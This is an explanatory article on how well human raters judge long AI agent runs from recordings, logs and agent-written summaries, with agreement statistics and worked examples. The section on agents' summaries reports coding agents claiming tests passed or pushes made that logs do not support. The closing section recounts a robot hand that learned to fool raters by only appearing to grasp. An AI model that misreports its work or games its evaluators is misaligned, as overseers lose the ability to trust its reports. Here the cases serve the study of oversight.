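# How reliably non-expert raters judge long AI agent runs from recordings

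## What is judged, by whom, and from what record

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking through websites, editing files, operating a phone or playing a video game. Afterwards, people often watch a video or read a log of the run and judge how well the agent did. Developers use these verdicts to compare agents, train them and decide whether to rely on them. Tasks have grown from a few clicks to a hundred steps or more, and many raters have no professional skill in the task the agent performed. How reliable their verdicts are depends on what they saw, which question they answered and who they were.

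### Runs and recordings

A *trajectory*, or *run*, is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions on one task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents that use a web browser, also records the agent's stated reason for each action and ends each run with an observation. Each observation contains a screenshot, the page's code structure and a text outline of the page's elements. The raters saw only the screenshot for each observation, but could open the outline or the website itself when the screenshot left them unsure.

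The *recording* is whatever the rater is given, and it nearly always leaves out part of the run. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, gave raters of phone agents video playback along with screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning for each step. Raters of Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, described in *SIMA 2* (2025), watched video. Other raters work from a text log. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an interface that combines a plan, a line of text for each action, linked screenshots, summaries of groups of actions and a final answer.

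The least detailed kind of recording is a summary, which the agent often writes itself. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of their actions across more than 5,000 sessions with real developers. A closing message referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. No human readers took part, so the study doesn't show how people would interpret the messages.

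### Three questions a rater may answer

An *outcome judgment* is a verdict on whether the agent achieved the goal. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, phrase this as a yes-or-no question: "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" Under their guidelines, rounding $5.95 to $6 does not count as a failure, but adding a warranty the user didn't request does.

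A *process judgment* is a verdict on whether the agent's steps were sound. Rosset and colleagues score the steps against a list of criteria for each task, dividing the points earned by the points available on the criteria that apply. This verdict can differ from the verdict on the outcome. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login page, with no password to enter, gets full process credit although the user ends up with nothing. *CUARewardBench* (2025) evaluates single steps, counting a step as correct if it makes eventual success more likely. Its annotators marked some steps as bad in successful runs and some as good in failed ones.

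*Error localization* means naming the step at which a failed run first went decisively wrong. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the earliest recorded step that introduces an error which matters to the failure and is never repaired. Steps that only pass the error along do not count, so if one agent follows another's faulty instruction, the error is located at the instruction. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the task could still have been solved without that step. This makes localization different from the other two judgments, because the rater has to reason about a run that never happened.

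Some studies also cover harm. Lù and colleagues had raters note unintended side effects and pointless repetition. *RealGUINoise* (2026) labels success and safety separately, so a run can be labeled both successful and unsafe.

### One run, seen whole and in part

Zhang and colleagues' description of a 223-step run shows how much the recording matters. A user wants a three-day trip for one person from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale on a $1,200 budget. Several agents work on it together, with separate roles for accommodation, planning, checking and overall management.

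At step 72, a search returns prices for several properties. In steps 73 to 77, the accommodation agent lists five candidates and treats each price as the total for two nights. At step 74, it records a one-bedroom in Lefferts Garden as $317 for two nights. It recommends that property at step 83 and calculates the remaining budget, which the planner assigns to food and activities at step 86. The checking agent approves, and when it reviews the accommodation again after the transport changes, it keeps the same reading of the price. Near the end, the manager corrects a mistake in the food and activities figure, from $357 to $257, but leaves the lodging at $317.

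But TravelPlanner, the benchmark that supplied the task, defines its prices as nightly rates, so two nights cost $634. The flights cost $596, which brings the trip to $1,230 before meals. In the human reference, the root cause is step 73, where the misreading first appears.

Zhang and colleagues gave their annotators the complete log, so how people would judge only part of it has to be inferred. Someone who saw only the last few steps would see the manager fix an arithmetic error, which looks diligent, and then an itinerary that lists the apartment for both nights. The itinerary gives no lodging price, so they could not use it to check the budget. Someone who saw only the middle, say from step 83 to the checking agent's approval, would see a consistent budget being approved and would probably call the process sound. Someone who read a summary based on the agents' own figures would see $596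 for flights and $317 for lodging, a total of $913, which is well within the limit.

Even with the whole log, a rater needs the benchmark's pricing rule or enough experience of booking rooms to be suspicious, because the search result at step 72 does not show whether its prices are per night. TravelPlanner's automatic evaluator marked this run as failed because the plan violated common sense, and it never ran the budget test. A rater could therefore correctly judge that the run failed without noticing the price.

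### Why people do the judging

A program can judge a result more cheaply than a human rater can, provided the result leaves evidence the program can read. In research environments, the SIMA team could use the true state of the world. Commercial games rarely expose that state, so for those the team wrote programs that look for particular text on the screen. For tasks that neither method could easily handle, it collected five human ratings per video. Some goals are very hard for a program to check, such as one of the Minecraft tasks in *BEDD* (2023), by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, which is to build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.

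Automatic checks also make mistakes on tasks they are supposed to cover. In the data of Lù and colleagues, the official rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3% of the failing verdicts audited across five benchmarks were wrong, mostly because the checker rejected acceptable behavior and otherwise because the task itself was broken. Error rates varied by benchmark, and the audit detected no errors in 24 verdicts from WorkArena. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 27 of 82 audited tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

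Checks can also be too lenient. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four open-source maintainers to review AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

Human verdicts are used in several ways, and errors have different consequences in each. One use is ranking agents, where Wang and colleagues warn that a judge who misclassifies even 10 to 15% of runs can shift the ranking substantially. Verdicts also serve as labels for testing *automated judges*, AI models that give verdicts on runs in place of people. A third use is training *reward models*, which learn from human judgments to score behavior and whose scores are then used to train the agent. The SIMA team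 used ratings to calibrate such models. Accepting a failed run is particularly harmful in this third use, because training then reinforces the failure. Partly for this reason, Lù and colleagues chose precision, the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded, as their main measure of automated judges. For ranking, though, Wang and colleagues found that how faithfully automated judges ordered the agents was associated with their overall accuracy but not with their precision.

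The last use is deciding whether to trust a system, or at least one piece of its work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people whether an agent's answer was correct. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) had developers read records of coding runs as if deciding whether to use the output, but told them beforehand that the task had been completed correctly. Their ratings therefore concern how the agent worked and cannot show whether the developers would have caught a failure.

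### Who "human annotators" are

Papers often report that "human annotators" labeled the runs, but the phrase covers very different people. The two human annotators in *LPS-Bench* (2026) were internal staff with backgrounds in AI agents and agent safety. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) openly reports using a language model, Claude, as the annotator instead of a human.

| Kind of rater | Who they were | What they judged |
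|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, hired for small paid tasks through an online platform | 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (Milani and colleagues) | Minecraft videos |
| Managed contractors | Annotators supplied by the company Browserbase (Rosset and colleagues) | 106 web runs |
| Graduate students | Nine students (Wang and colleagues); 22 computer science students (Zhang and colleagues); ten graduate AI researchers (Hu and colleagues) | Phone runs; failed runs of several kinds; failed desktop runs |
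| Technology employees | Twelve staff of one large firm, in the first of three studies (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Web tasks they had delegated to an agent |
| Domain experts | Four project maintainers (METR); developers with at least five years' experience (*ParanoiaEval*) | Finished code; records of coding runs |
| Agent researchers | Six researchers (Lù and colleagues); four members of the research team (*RealGUINoise*) | Web runs; runs on screens with added disturbances |

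A *non-expert rater* here is someone who judges runs without professional skill in the task the agent performed. The same rater in the table can therefore be a non-expert on some runs and close to an expert on others. The students who worked for Zhang and colleagues judged 1,140 runs in the final dataset. Of these, 685 involved travel planning, where a computer science student is a layperson, and 128 involved software repair, where the same student is closer to an expert. The students could also read an agent's log, which most laypeople can't, so results from graduate students probably overstate how well non-experts in general judge runs.

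The Minecraft organizers screened even the crowdworkers. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) lists their requirements as an acceptance rate above 99% on previous work, more than 10,000 accepted tasks and a questionnaire on basic Minecraft knowledge.

To measure whether a rater is right, researchers need a *reference label*, the verdict they treat as correct. It usually comes from other raters. Wang and colleagues had annotators discuss disputed runs until they agreed on a label. Zhang and colleagues sent disagreements to two experts and, in a final review, dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because no clear answer emerged. Dropping unclear cases gives cleaner labels, but the remaining runs are easier to judge than those raters meet in practice. Reference labels also depend on the guidelines. Rosset and colleagues applied their own rules for outcomes to 30 runs that the expert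 annotators of *AgentRewardBench* had marked successful, and judged eight of them failures. *OSReward* (2026), which collects three independent labels per run, states that human labels "bound what the study can conclude".

### How long is long

Researchers call a task "long-horizon" when it takes many steps, but they don't agree on how many. The desktop tasks that Hu and colleagues used average over 60 steps. The failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* average 156 steps, and the longest has 728. In Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs, the median is 10 steps.

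The number of steps in a run is a poor guide to the rater's workload because steps vary so much in size. Minecraft registers an action 20 times a second, so a three-minute search for a cave can contain 3,600 steps. In a text log, a single step may be a long message or a page of search results. Viewing time is a more useful measure. Human players in the dataset of Milani and colleagues took about a minute on average to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house, with a limit of twelve. Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on one run.

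The middle third of the travel-planning logs, by length, run from about 130,000 to 186,000 characters. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, reading one in full would take between an hour and a half and two hours. The annotators had machine-written summaries to help them navigate the logs and could go back to the original text, but most of them are unlikely to have read every line in the time they had.

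## Agreement between raters, and how it differs from accuracy

Two people who each spend half an hour on the same log can reach different verdicts. Researchers often measure how frequently this happens, partly because it requires only a second rater, whereas measuring accuracy requires a reference label, which can be hard to establish for a long run. High agreement shows only that the raters gave the same answer, though papers cite it as evidence that their labels are good. Two raters who both mistake a nightly price for the total cost of a stay will wrongly agree that the trip is within budget.

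### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the share of runs on which two raters give the same verdict. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how often raters pass a run. If an agent nearly always fails, two people who mark every run as failed without watching any will agree 100% of the time and nearly always be right.

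*Kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would result if each rater kept the same overall pass rate but handed out passes and fails at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a pass-or-fail verdict, chance agreement is the probability that both raters would pass a run by chance plus the probability that both would fail it by chance.

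Suppose two raters judge 100 runs and agree on 86 of them. If each rater passes 50 runs, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.72. If each rater passes 90 runs, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22.

The difference affects how often the raters agree on failures. When each rater fails 50 of the 100 runs, they agree on 43 of those failures, so if one rater fails a run, the other also fails it 86% of the time. When each fails only 10, they agree on three, and the rate drops to 30%, which is a serious weakness if the ratings are meant to catch failures.

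Kappa can be close to zero despite strong raw agreement when one verdict is much more common than the other. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. A low kappa may therefore result from an uneven mix of passes and failures rather than from careless raters. Kappas from sets with very different pass rates are hard to compare, so it helps to know the raw agreement and the pass rate as well.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is a related measure that works with any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which it estimates from all the raters' pooled answers. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. Krippendorff proposed 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

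### Whether the run succeeded

Raters agree fairly well on whether an agent achieved its goal. Wang and colleagues had nine graduate students, all experienced Android users, label 931 phone runs as successes or failures. Two to four students labeled each run independently, and pairs agreed 88.4% of the time on average. In the final labels, 52.8% of the runs were successes. If individual students passed runs at about that rate, chance agreement would be close to 50% and kappa about 0.77. The runs were fairly short, and all but 12 had 48 screenshots or fewer. Lù and colleagues found similar agreement, 89.3%, among expert raters of web runs, measured on one combination of agent and benchmark.

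The desktop runs in the study by Hu and colleagues were longer, at about 60 steps. Ten graduate students in AI marked every item on a task's scoring rubric as passed or failed, and a run counted as complete only if it passed every item. For three of the agents, a second student independently labeled 30% of the runs. Agreement was 98.6% for OpenCUA-72B, 97.7% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 89.2% for EvoCUA-32B. The kappas, in the same order, were 0.86, 0.88 and 0.77, so OpenCUA-72B had the highest raw agreement but not the highest kappa.

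The pass rates explain this. Solving the kappa formula for the share of runs the students passed gives about 5% for OpenCUA, about 10% for Qwen and more than a third for EvoCUA. Most of the agreement about OpenCUA therefore came from two students both recognizing that a run had failed. Hu and colleagues also give an F1 score, which leaves out the runs that both raters failed. For two raters, it is twice the number of runs both passed, divided by the total number of passes they gave. The agents' F1 scores are much closer together, from 0.85 to 0.89.

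The paper's main text gives the 98.6% figure in a sentence about how the students isolated the root cause of each failure, but the detailed table in the appendix covers only whether the run completed its task. The figure therefore should not count as evidence that people agree on where a run went wrong.

DeepMind reported comparable results several years earlier in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). Its agents moved around a virtual playroom full of toys and furniture, where one player gave an instruction and another carried it out. Human raters then watched short recordings, which DeepMind had trimmed to 75 seconds at most, and judged whether each player had succeeded. When the players were human, individual verdicts matched the majority verdict 87.6% of the time for one role and 91.9% for the other. (The text and the table in the paper assign these two figures to opposite roles.)

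Agreement with the majority gives higher figures than agreement between pairs, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If three people had rated every recording, for example, 88% agreement with the majority would correspond to 76% agreement between pairs. DeepMind's figures therefore can't be compared directly with the 88.4% for phone runs.

The playroom study also contains a real case of the base-rate problem. One agent received no visual input and carried out only about 2% of its instructions. Raters matched the majority on 98.2% of its recordings. DeepMind also calculated the match separately for recordings that the majority passed and recordings that it failed, and the average of those two rates was only 84.3%. This implies that an individual rater agreed with the majority only about 70% of the time on the few recordings it passed.

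### Where the run went wrong

Agreement is much lower when raters have to locate an error. Zhang and colleagues had 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science annotate runs that the students already knew had failed. The students had to name the step that caused each failure and the agent responsible, since most of these runs involved several agents with different roles. For 294 runs, more than one student submitted a usable answer, which produced 310 pairs of answers to compare.

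The two students in a pair blamed the same role 66.1% of the time and chose the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart.

Many of these disagreements may have been near misses. In the Fort Lauderdale trip, for example, one student might have picked step 73 and another step 74, where the misread price of the chosen apartment appears. They would have found the same mistake but still counted as disagreeing.

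But near misses account for only a small part of the disagreement. Of the 185 pairs that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other, and counting those as matches raises agreement only to 50.3%. In most of the other pairs, the two students seem to have had different explanations of the failure. The median distance between two students' steps was zero when they blamed the same role and 42 when they blamed different roles.

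This is still far better than guessing. Half the runs in the benchmark have at least 145 steps, so two random choices would almost never match. Answers of this quality can also be good enough for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues used the 294 runs to compare six automated methods of finding the root cause. They repeated the comparison 10,000 times, each time replacing the final label for every run with one student's answer, chosen at random. The same method had the highest exact-step accuracy in every repetition. Under the more lenient five-step rule, the order of the weaker methods was less stable, and the complete ranking stayed the same in only 72% of repetitions.

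A safety benchmark shows a similar contrast between a verdict and its explanation. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent runs averaging nine turns. Each run is labelled safe or unsafe, and unsafe runs have three further labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm. Five reviewers audited the whole set. They changed five of the safe-or-unsafe labels (0.5%) and 165 of the more detailed ones (about 11%). Because reviewers may be inclined to leave a label alone when they can see it, these correction rates don't measure how often they would have agreed if they had labelled the runs from scratch.

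### When someone should have stepped in

The lowest agreement comes from a study of when to interrupt an agent. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, gave three trained annotators the same record of 56 actions, in which an agent based on Claude struggled for a long stretch before repairing a bug in an astronomy software package. For each action, the annotators marked whether the agent needed to pause, to reflect on alternatives or to clarify what it was confused about. They were told that intervention should be the exception.

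Annotator A flagged eight actions, annotator B six and annotator C fifteen. No action received a flag from all three.

A and B agreed on whether to flag 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, the same raw agreement as in the worked example above. But most of that agreement came from actions that neither flagged. B flagged only three of the eight actions that A flagged, and their kappa was 0.35. A and C had a kappa of 0.09. B and C had no flags in common, and their kappa was −0.18, which is worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha for all three annotators was 0.05.

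They also disagreed about what kind of intervention the agent needed. Alpha was 0.23 for reflecting and −0.11 for clarifying. Alpha was uninformative for pausing because C never used that option.

With one run and so few flags, each of these numbers depends on a handful of decisions. If B had moved a single flag to another action that A had flagged, their kappa would have risen from 0.35 to 0.51. The study is good evidence that careful people with the same instructions can disagree about when to intervene, but it is too small to show how much they usually disagree.

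### Does agreement fall as the question moves from result to cause?

These studies suggest that the result of a run is easier to judge than its cause, because the result is often visible at the end of the recording, while the rater has to reconstruct the cause from many earlier steps. Deciding when to intervene is harder still, because the rater has to imagine what would have happened otherwise and decide how much floundering to tolerate. If this is right, raters should agree most about results, less about causes, and least about when to intervene.

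| Question | Raters | Runs | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run succeed? (Wang and colleagues) | Nine graduate students | Phone runs, nearly all with 48 screenshots or fewer | 88% | Kappa about 0.77 (estimated) |
| Did the run succeed? (Hu and colleagues) | Ten graduate students in AI | Desktop runs of about 60 steps | 89 to 99% | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Which role was responsible? (Zhang and colleagues) | 22 computer science students | Failed runs, 156 steps on average | 66% | Kappa about 0.5 (estimated) |
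| Which step was the cause? (Zhang and colleagues) | The same students | The same runs | 40% | Kappa about 0.4 (estimated) |
| When should someone intervene? (Modgil) | Three trained annotators | One coding run of 56 actions | 73% | Alpha 0.05 |

The estimate for roles assumes that the 294 runs had the same mix of tasks and responsible roles as the full benchmark. Chance agreement on steps is small enough to ignore.

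The last column fits the explanation, but the raw figures do not. Raw agreement on when to intervene is higher than on the responsible role because the annotators left most actions unflagged. Raw agreement also depends on the number of possible answers, which is two for a verdict on success but more than a hundred for a root cause that could be any step. That accounts for part of the gap between agreement on the role and agreement on the step, which looks much smaller after correcting for chance.

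The rows also differ in the agents' tasks and the raters' training, and the students who located errors saw only failed runs. Hu and colleagues gave their students an itemized rubric, which probably made it easier to agree about success. Run length varied too, but it can't fully explain the differences in agreement, because the coding run in Modgil's study was about as long as the desktop runs and agreement was far lower.

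Comparisons within a single study are more informative because they keep the raters and the runs the same. The ATBench audit is the closest to a direct test. Its reviewers corrected explanations far more often than verdicts, even in runs of only nine turns. The comparison between role and step also goes in the expected direction, but both questions are about the cause.

Questions about causes don't always produce disagreement, however. Wang and colleagues examined cases where automated judges had misjudged a run, and sorted the reasons into seven categories. Two codings of the same sample agreed with a kappa of 0.957, though explaining a judge's mistake is a different task from finding the origin of an error in a long log. A short list of well-defined answers may affect agreement as much as whether the question is about a result or a cause.

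The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A safer conclusion is that agreement on success is weak evidence of agreement on anything else. If a paper reports 90% agreement on outcomes, its labels for root causes, or for good and bad steps, may still be less dependable.

### From "they agree" to "they are right"

Low agreement does put an upper limit on raters' average accuracy. If a question has one right answer, two raters who answer differently can't both be right, so a pair who agree on 88.4% of runs can have an average accuracy of at most 94.2%. They reach this limit if they are right every time they agree, since exactly one of them is right each time they disagree.

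The same reasoning applies to the students who located errors. They chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs. If each failure had a single correct step, at most one of the two could be right in the remaining 59.7%, so their average accuracy was no higher than about 70%, regardless of the final labels.

High agreement does not imply high accuracy. Two raters who agree on 88.4% of runs could in principle be wrong on every run they agree on, which would give them an average accuracy of 5.8%. Nobody would expect that with phone runs, but the agreement figure alone can't rule it out. Anyone who argues that raters are right because they agree needs several further premises.

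The agreement has to be higher than the base rate alone would produce. Raters agreed 98% of the time about the playroom agent without vision, but they disagreed considerably about its few successes.

Raters can also agree on a wrong label if they aren't answering the researcher's question. If two raters overlook a rule that unrequested purchases count as failures, they will give the same wrong label to a run that fails only for that reason.

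For agreement to be evidence of accuracy, the raters' mistakes also have to be independent. Raters who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because people who watch the same recording will miss the same off-screen event, and people with similar training may make the same assumptions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the students could consult summaries that all came from the same language model. They had to support their answers with evidence from the original log, which reduces the risk, but if a summary left out the decisive step, every student who relied on it would have been more likely to miss that step.

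Finally, estimating accuracy from agreement requires each rater to be right more often than wrong on the kind of run in question. If two raters are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, the probability that they agree on a yes-or-no question is a² + (1 − a)², where a is their accuracy. If they agree 88.4% of the time, their accuracy could be about 94% or about 6%, and we can choose 94% only by assuming that raters are usually right. That assumption may hold on average but fail for a particular kind of run, such as one that ends with a convincing but false report of success.

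Comparing raters with a reference label doesn't always measure accuracy, because the label may itself come from agreement. In the tables of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, "accuracy" means the rate at which individual raters matched the majority, so a mistake made by most raters would count as correct. Zhang and colleagues had experts review their final labels, but they note that neither the agreement between students nor the 10,000 repeated comparisons estimates how accurate those labels are.

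### What a majority vote can fix

A common response to unreliable raters is to use more of them, as the SIMA team did with its five ratings per video. The Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically in 1785 that a majority is more reliable than a single voter if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time.

Suppose that five independent raters each judge 70% of runs correctly. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability 0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 84%. Now suppose that a certain kind of run misleads most people, so that each rater is right only 39% of the time. The same calculation gives about 30%, so the majority is right less often than a single rater, and adding more raters would lower its accuracy further.

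In practice, a set of runs may contain both kinds. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the runs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something in the recording is misleading. Their overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right about 79% of the time instead of 84%. With a very large number of raters, the majority's accuracy would settle at 80%, because it would be right on nearly all of the ordinary runs and wrong on nearly all of the misleading ones.

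Two raters who are each 70% accurate agree 58% of the time when every run is equally difficult. When a fifth of the runs are misleading, they agree 66% of the time because they tend to make the same mistakes, but the majority vote is less accurate. A researcher who looked only at agreement would conclude that the second set of labels was better.

| Five raters, each right on 70% of runs overall | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of the majority |
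|---|---|---|
| All runs equally difficult | 58% | 84% |
| One run in five misleading | 66% | 79% |

Voting also works poorly when there are many possible answers. Three people who each look for the root cause of a failure may name three different steps, which leaves no majority.

A majority vote may look like a consensus but mostly reflect one rater's opinion. In Modgil's study, at least two of the three annotators flagged the same action in six cases. Annotator A was in the majority every time, because B and C never flagged the same action. A majority vote would therefore have kept six of the eight actions on A's original list and added none.

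### Disagreement about what the question means

Raters sometimes disagree because the task is unclear and careful people can reasonably interpret it in different ways. Voting doesn't account for this, because it treats disagreement as noise around a correct answer. In the playroom study, DeepMind's researchers recognized that a rater might misread an instruction or stop paying attention, but also that two attentive raters might differ over whether one object is close enough to another to count as "near". They did not try to separate these cases.

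Some of its other results suggest that ambiguity was a factor. DeepMind asked human players to perform simple tasks and checked the results with a program. Players passed 93% of the time when the task was to lift an object, but only 65% of the time when it was to put one object near another, which the program defined as within one meter. Some of the failed attempts were probably ordinary mistakes. But the players received no feedback, and the researchers concluded that people's sense of having finished a task didn't always match the programmed rule.

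In another case, a player asked a partner to lift "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red toy airplane. The partner lifted a blue keyboard that was also next to the table. DeepMind regarded this as a success because the action fit the words. A careful rater who tried to work out what the speaker wanted could have marked it as a failure.

Instructions to raters can also be ambiguous. One of Modgil's annotators initially flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification. Modgil concluded that the annotator had thought the task was to describe each step rather than pick out the few that called for an intervention, and asked them to redo it with clearer instructions. The results include only the second attempt. Had the first been included, the agreement figures would have reflected that misunderstanding much more than the raters' ability to judge the agent.

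Annotators given the clearer brief still did not apply a common standard. For the same difficult stretch late in the run, one wanted the agent to clarify, another wanted it to reflect, and the third chose pausing for some actions and reflecting for others. Modgil argues that researchers should treat the timing of interventions as a spread of opinions across many raters rather than look for a single correct list. That seems sensible when the answer depends on how patient a supervisor should be, but less convincing when raters can get a fact wrong, such as whether a price covers one night or two.

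Root causes fall somewhere in between. Several mistakes may contribute to a failure, and which one counts as the root cause can depend on the definition. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest decisive error that is never repaired, whereas another benchmark they describe, TraceElephant, uses the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A third, MP-Bench, accepts more than one plausible step.

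Yet definitions can't account for all the disagreement among their students. In a practice round of 100 runs, pairs of students chose the same step 24.7% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the main round. Between the rounds, the researchers improved how students searched the logs and recorded evidence but didn't change the definition of a root cause. The two rounds used different runs, so the later runs may have been easier. If they weren't, the improvement suggests that some of the early disagreement came from incomplete searching rather than different ideas about what to look for.

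Having people rate some of the same runs again after a delay can help show why they disagree. A rater who keeps changing verdicts is probably inattentive or guessing, and averaging over more raters can help with that. A rater who gives the same verdict each time but consistently differs from the others is more likely to be applying a different standard. More votes won't settle which standard is right, so the researcher has to decide and then rewrite the instructions to make it clear.

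## What a recording shows and what it hides

A careful rater can still reach a wrong verdict if the recording doesn't contain the evidence. This is different from overlooking evidence in the recording. *VeriCUA* (2026), a study of automated checks on computer-use agents, describes a phone agent that chose a park although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Two of three automated judges passed the run. A person could have caught the mistake by going back to the map. But if the agent had never opened the map, nobody could have caught the mistake from the recording alone.

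One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether a good run and a bad run could produce the same recording. If they could, raters' accuracy is limited. For example, if ten runs leave identical recordings and three of them failed, a rater can do no better than pass all ten and be right about seven. More time and more raters won't help, although outside knowledge sometimes can, as with the nightly prices in the Fort Lauderdale trip.

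### Four kinds of recording

No recording covers pages the agent never visited. If an agent looks for the cheapest flight on a single site, even a complete video won't show a lower fare on another site. A rater may notice that the search was narrow, but would have to search independently to know whether the agent missed a cheaper flight. The main kinds of recording differ in what else they omit.

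| Recording | Off-screen state | Side effects | The agent's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Missing | Visible only if they appear on screen | Missing unless added as text |
| Screenshots | Missing | Visible only if on screen at the moment of capture | Missing unless added as text |
| Action log | Present where a command printed it | The command appears, but its effects may not | Sometimes present, in the agent's words |
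| Agent-written summary | Only what the agent mentions | Only what the agent mentions | Only what the agent mentions |

Off-screen state can matter even in simple tasks. In a case from *OpenComputer* (2026), an agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The result looks almost correct on screen, but a program can read each cell's exact contents from the file. State missing from the recording can also make a good run look bad. *VeriCUA* describes an agent that put a playback queue in the requested order, which could be confirmed only in the app's database. Both automated judges used for comparison marked the run as a failure.

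Side effects are harder still, because the rater may not know what to look for. *SCOUT* (2026) describes an agent whose change to file permissions let every user of the machine read hidden databases of login credentials. The screenshots didn't show which files the change had affected. Rosset and colleagues recommend a separate pass over each run to look for unrequested actions, since nobody can list them all in advance. That pass can only find side effects that left some trace in the recording.

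Video should capture events that screenshots miss, such as a warning that appears briefly between two steps, but a "video" may just be a series of screenshots. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, built their videos from one frame per step. They trained a model to judge these videos, and it correctly judged 84.0% of recordings of people using Ubuntu. The same base model, without that training, scored 58.5% when given the first and last screenshots and a list of actions.

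Much of that gap may come from the training, because the untrained model scored 69.0% on the videos. On Mac and Windows recordings, the untrained model scored lower with video (66.5%) than with the first and last screenshots (78.2%). The reported precision and recall also imply that the two tests had different proportions of successful runs. The comparison doesn't show which format is better for automated judges, and it included no human raters.

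### What agents leave out of their own summaries

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the closing message of a coding session refers to about one in eleven of the session's actions. That figure is low partly because they let each claim in a message match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions, even if one of them accurately described twenty edits. They also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct, and the small number of claims limits that score too. On their scale from 0 to 1, four correct actions out of 59 would score about 0.13, and the median score was 0.14. Both results show that the messages are brief, but they are not evidence that the messages mislead readers.

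Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans, logs and closing messages by reducing each to a sequence of actions of six types, such as reading files or running commands. On average, agents did not carry out 27.7% of their planned steps. When an agent followed its plan, its message tended to match the log more closely than the plan. The further it departed from the plan, the more its message resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. A developer who reads the message may therefore learn what the agent intended to do instead of what it did. The measure is coarse because most messages make few claims, and it doesn't show that the messages misstate results.

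Some messages made claims that the log didn't support. One said that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing changes to a remote repository, but the log contains no such command. A hand check of 99 claims found no supporting action for 63. The sample deliberately included every type of verdict from an automated checker, so this proportion isn't an estimate of how common unsupported claims are.

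A reader also can't count on a bad session having a noticeably less complete summary. The share of actions missing from the summary was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code than when they kept it unchanged.

Agents' admissions of failure may be more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, compared final reports with the record of the work. The record contradicted nine of the reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. One of the nine left out four declines in performance that the agent had recorded.

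*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's report may misdescribe a file's contents or give a wrong technical explanation even when the task succeeded. Confirming that the task succeeded therefore doesn't show that the rest of the report is accurate.

### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known example of a misleading recording dates from 2017, before today's language-model agents. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with a reward model based on people's choices between pairs of short clips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that each clip lasted one to two seconds and that contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer a question.

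OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a first-hand account of the project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of them, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The account doesn't report how many raters were fooled or how often.

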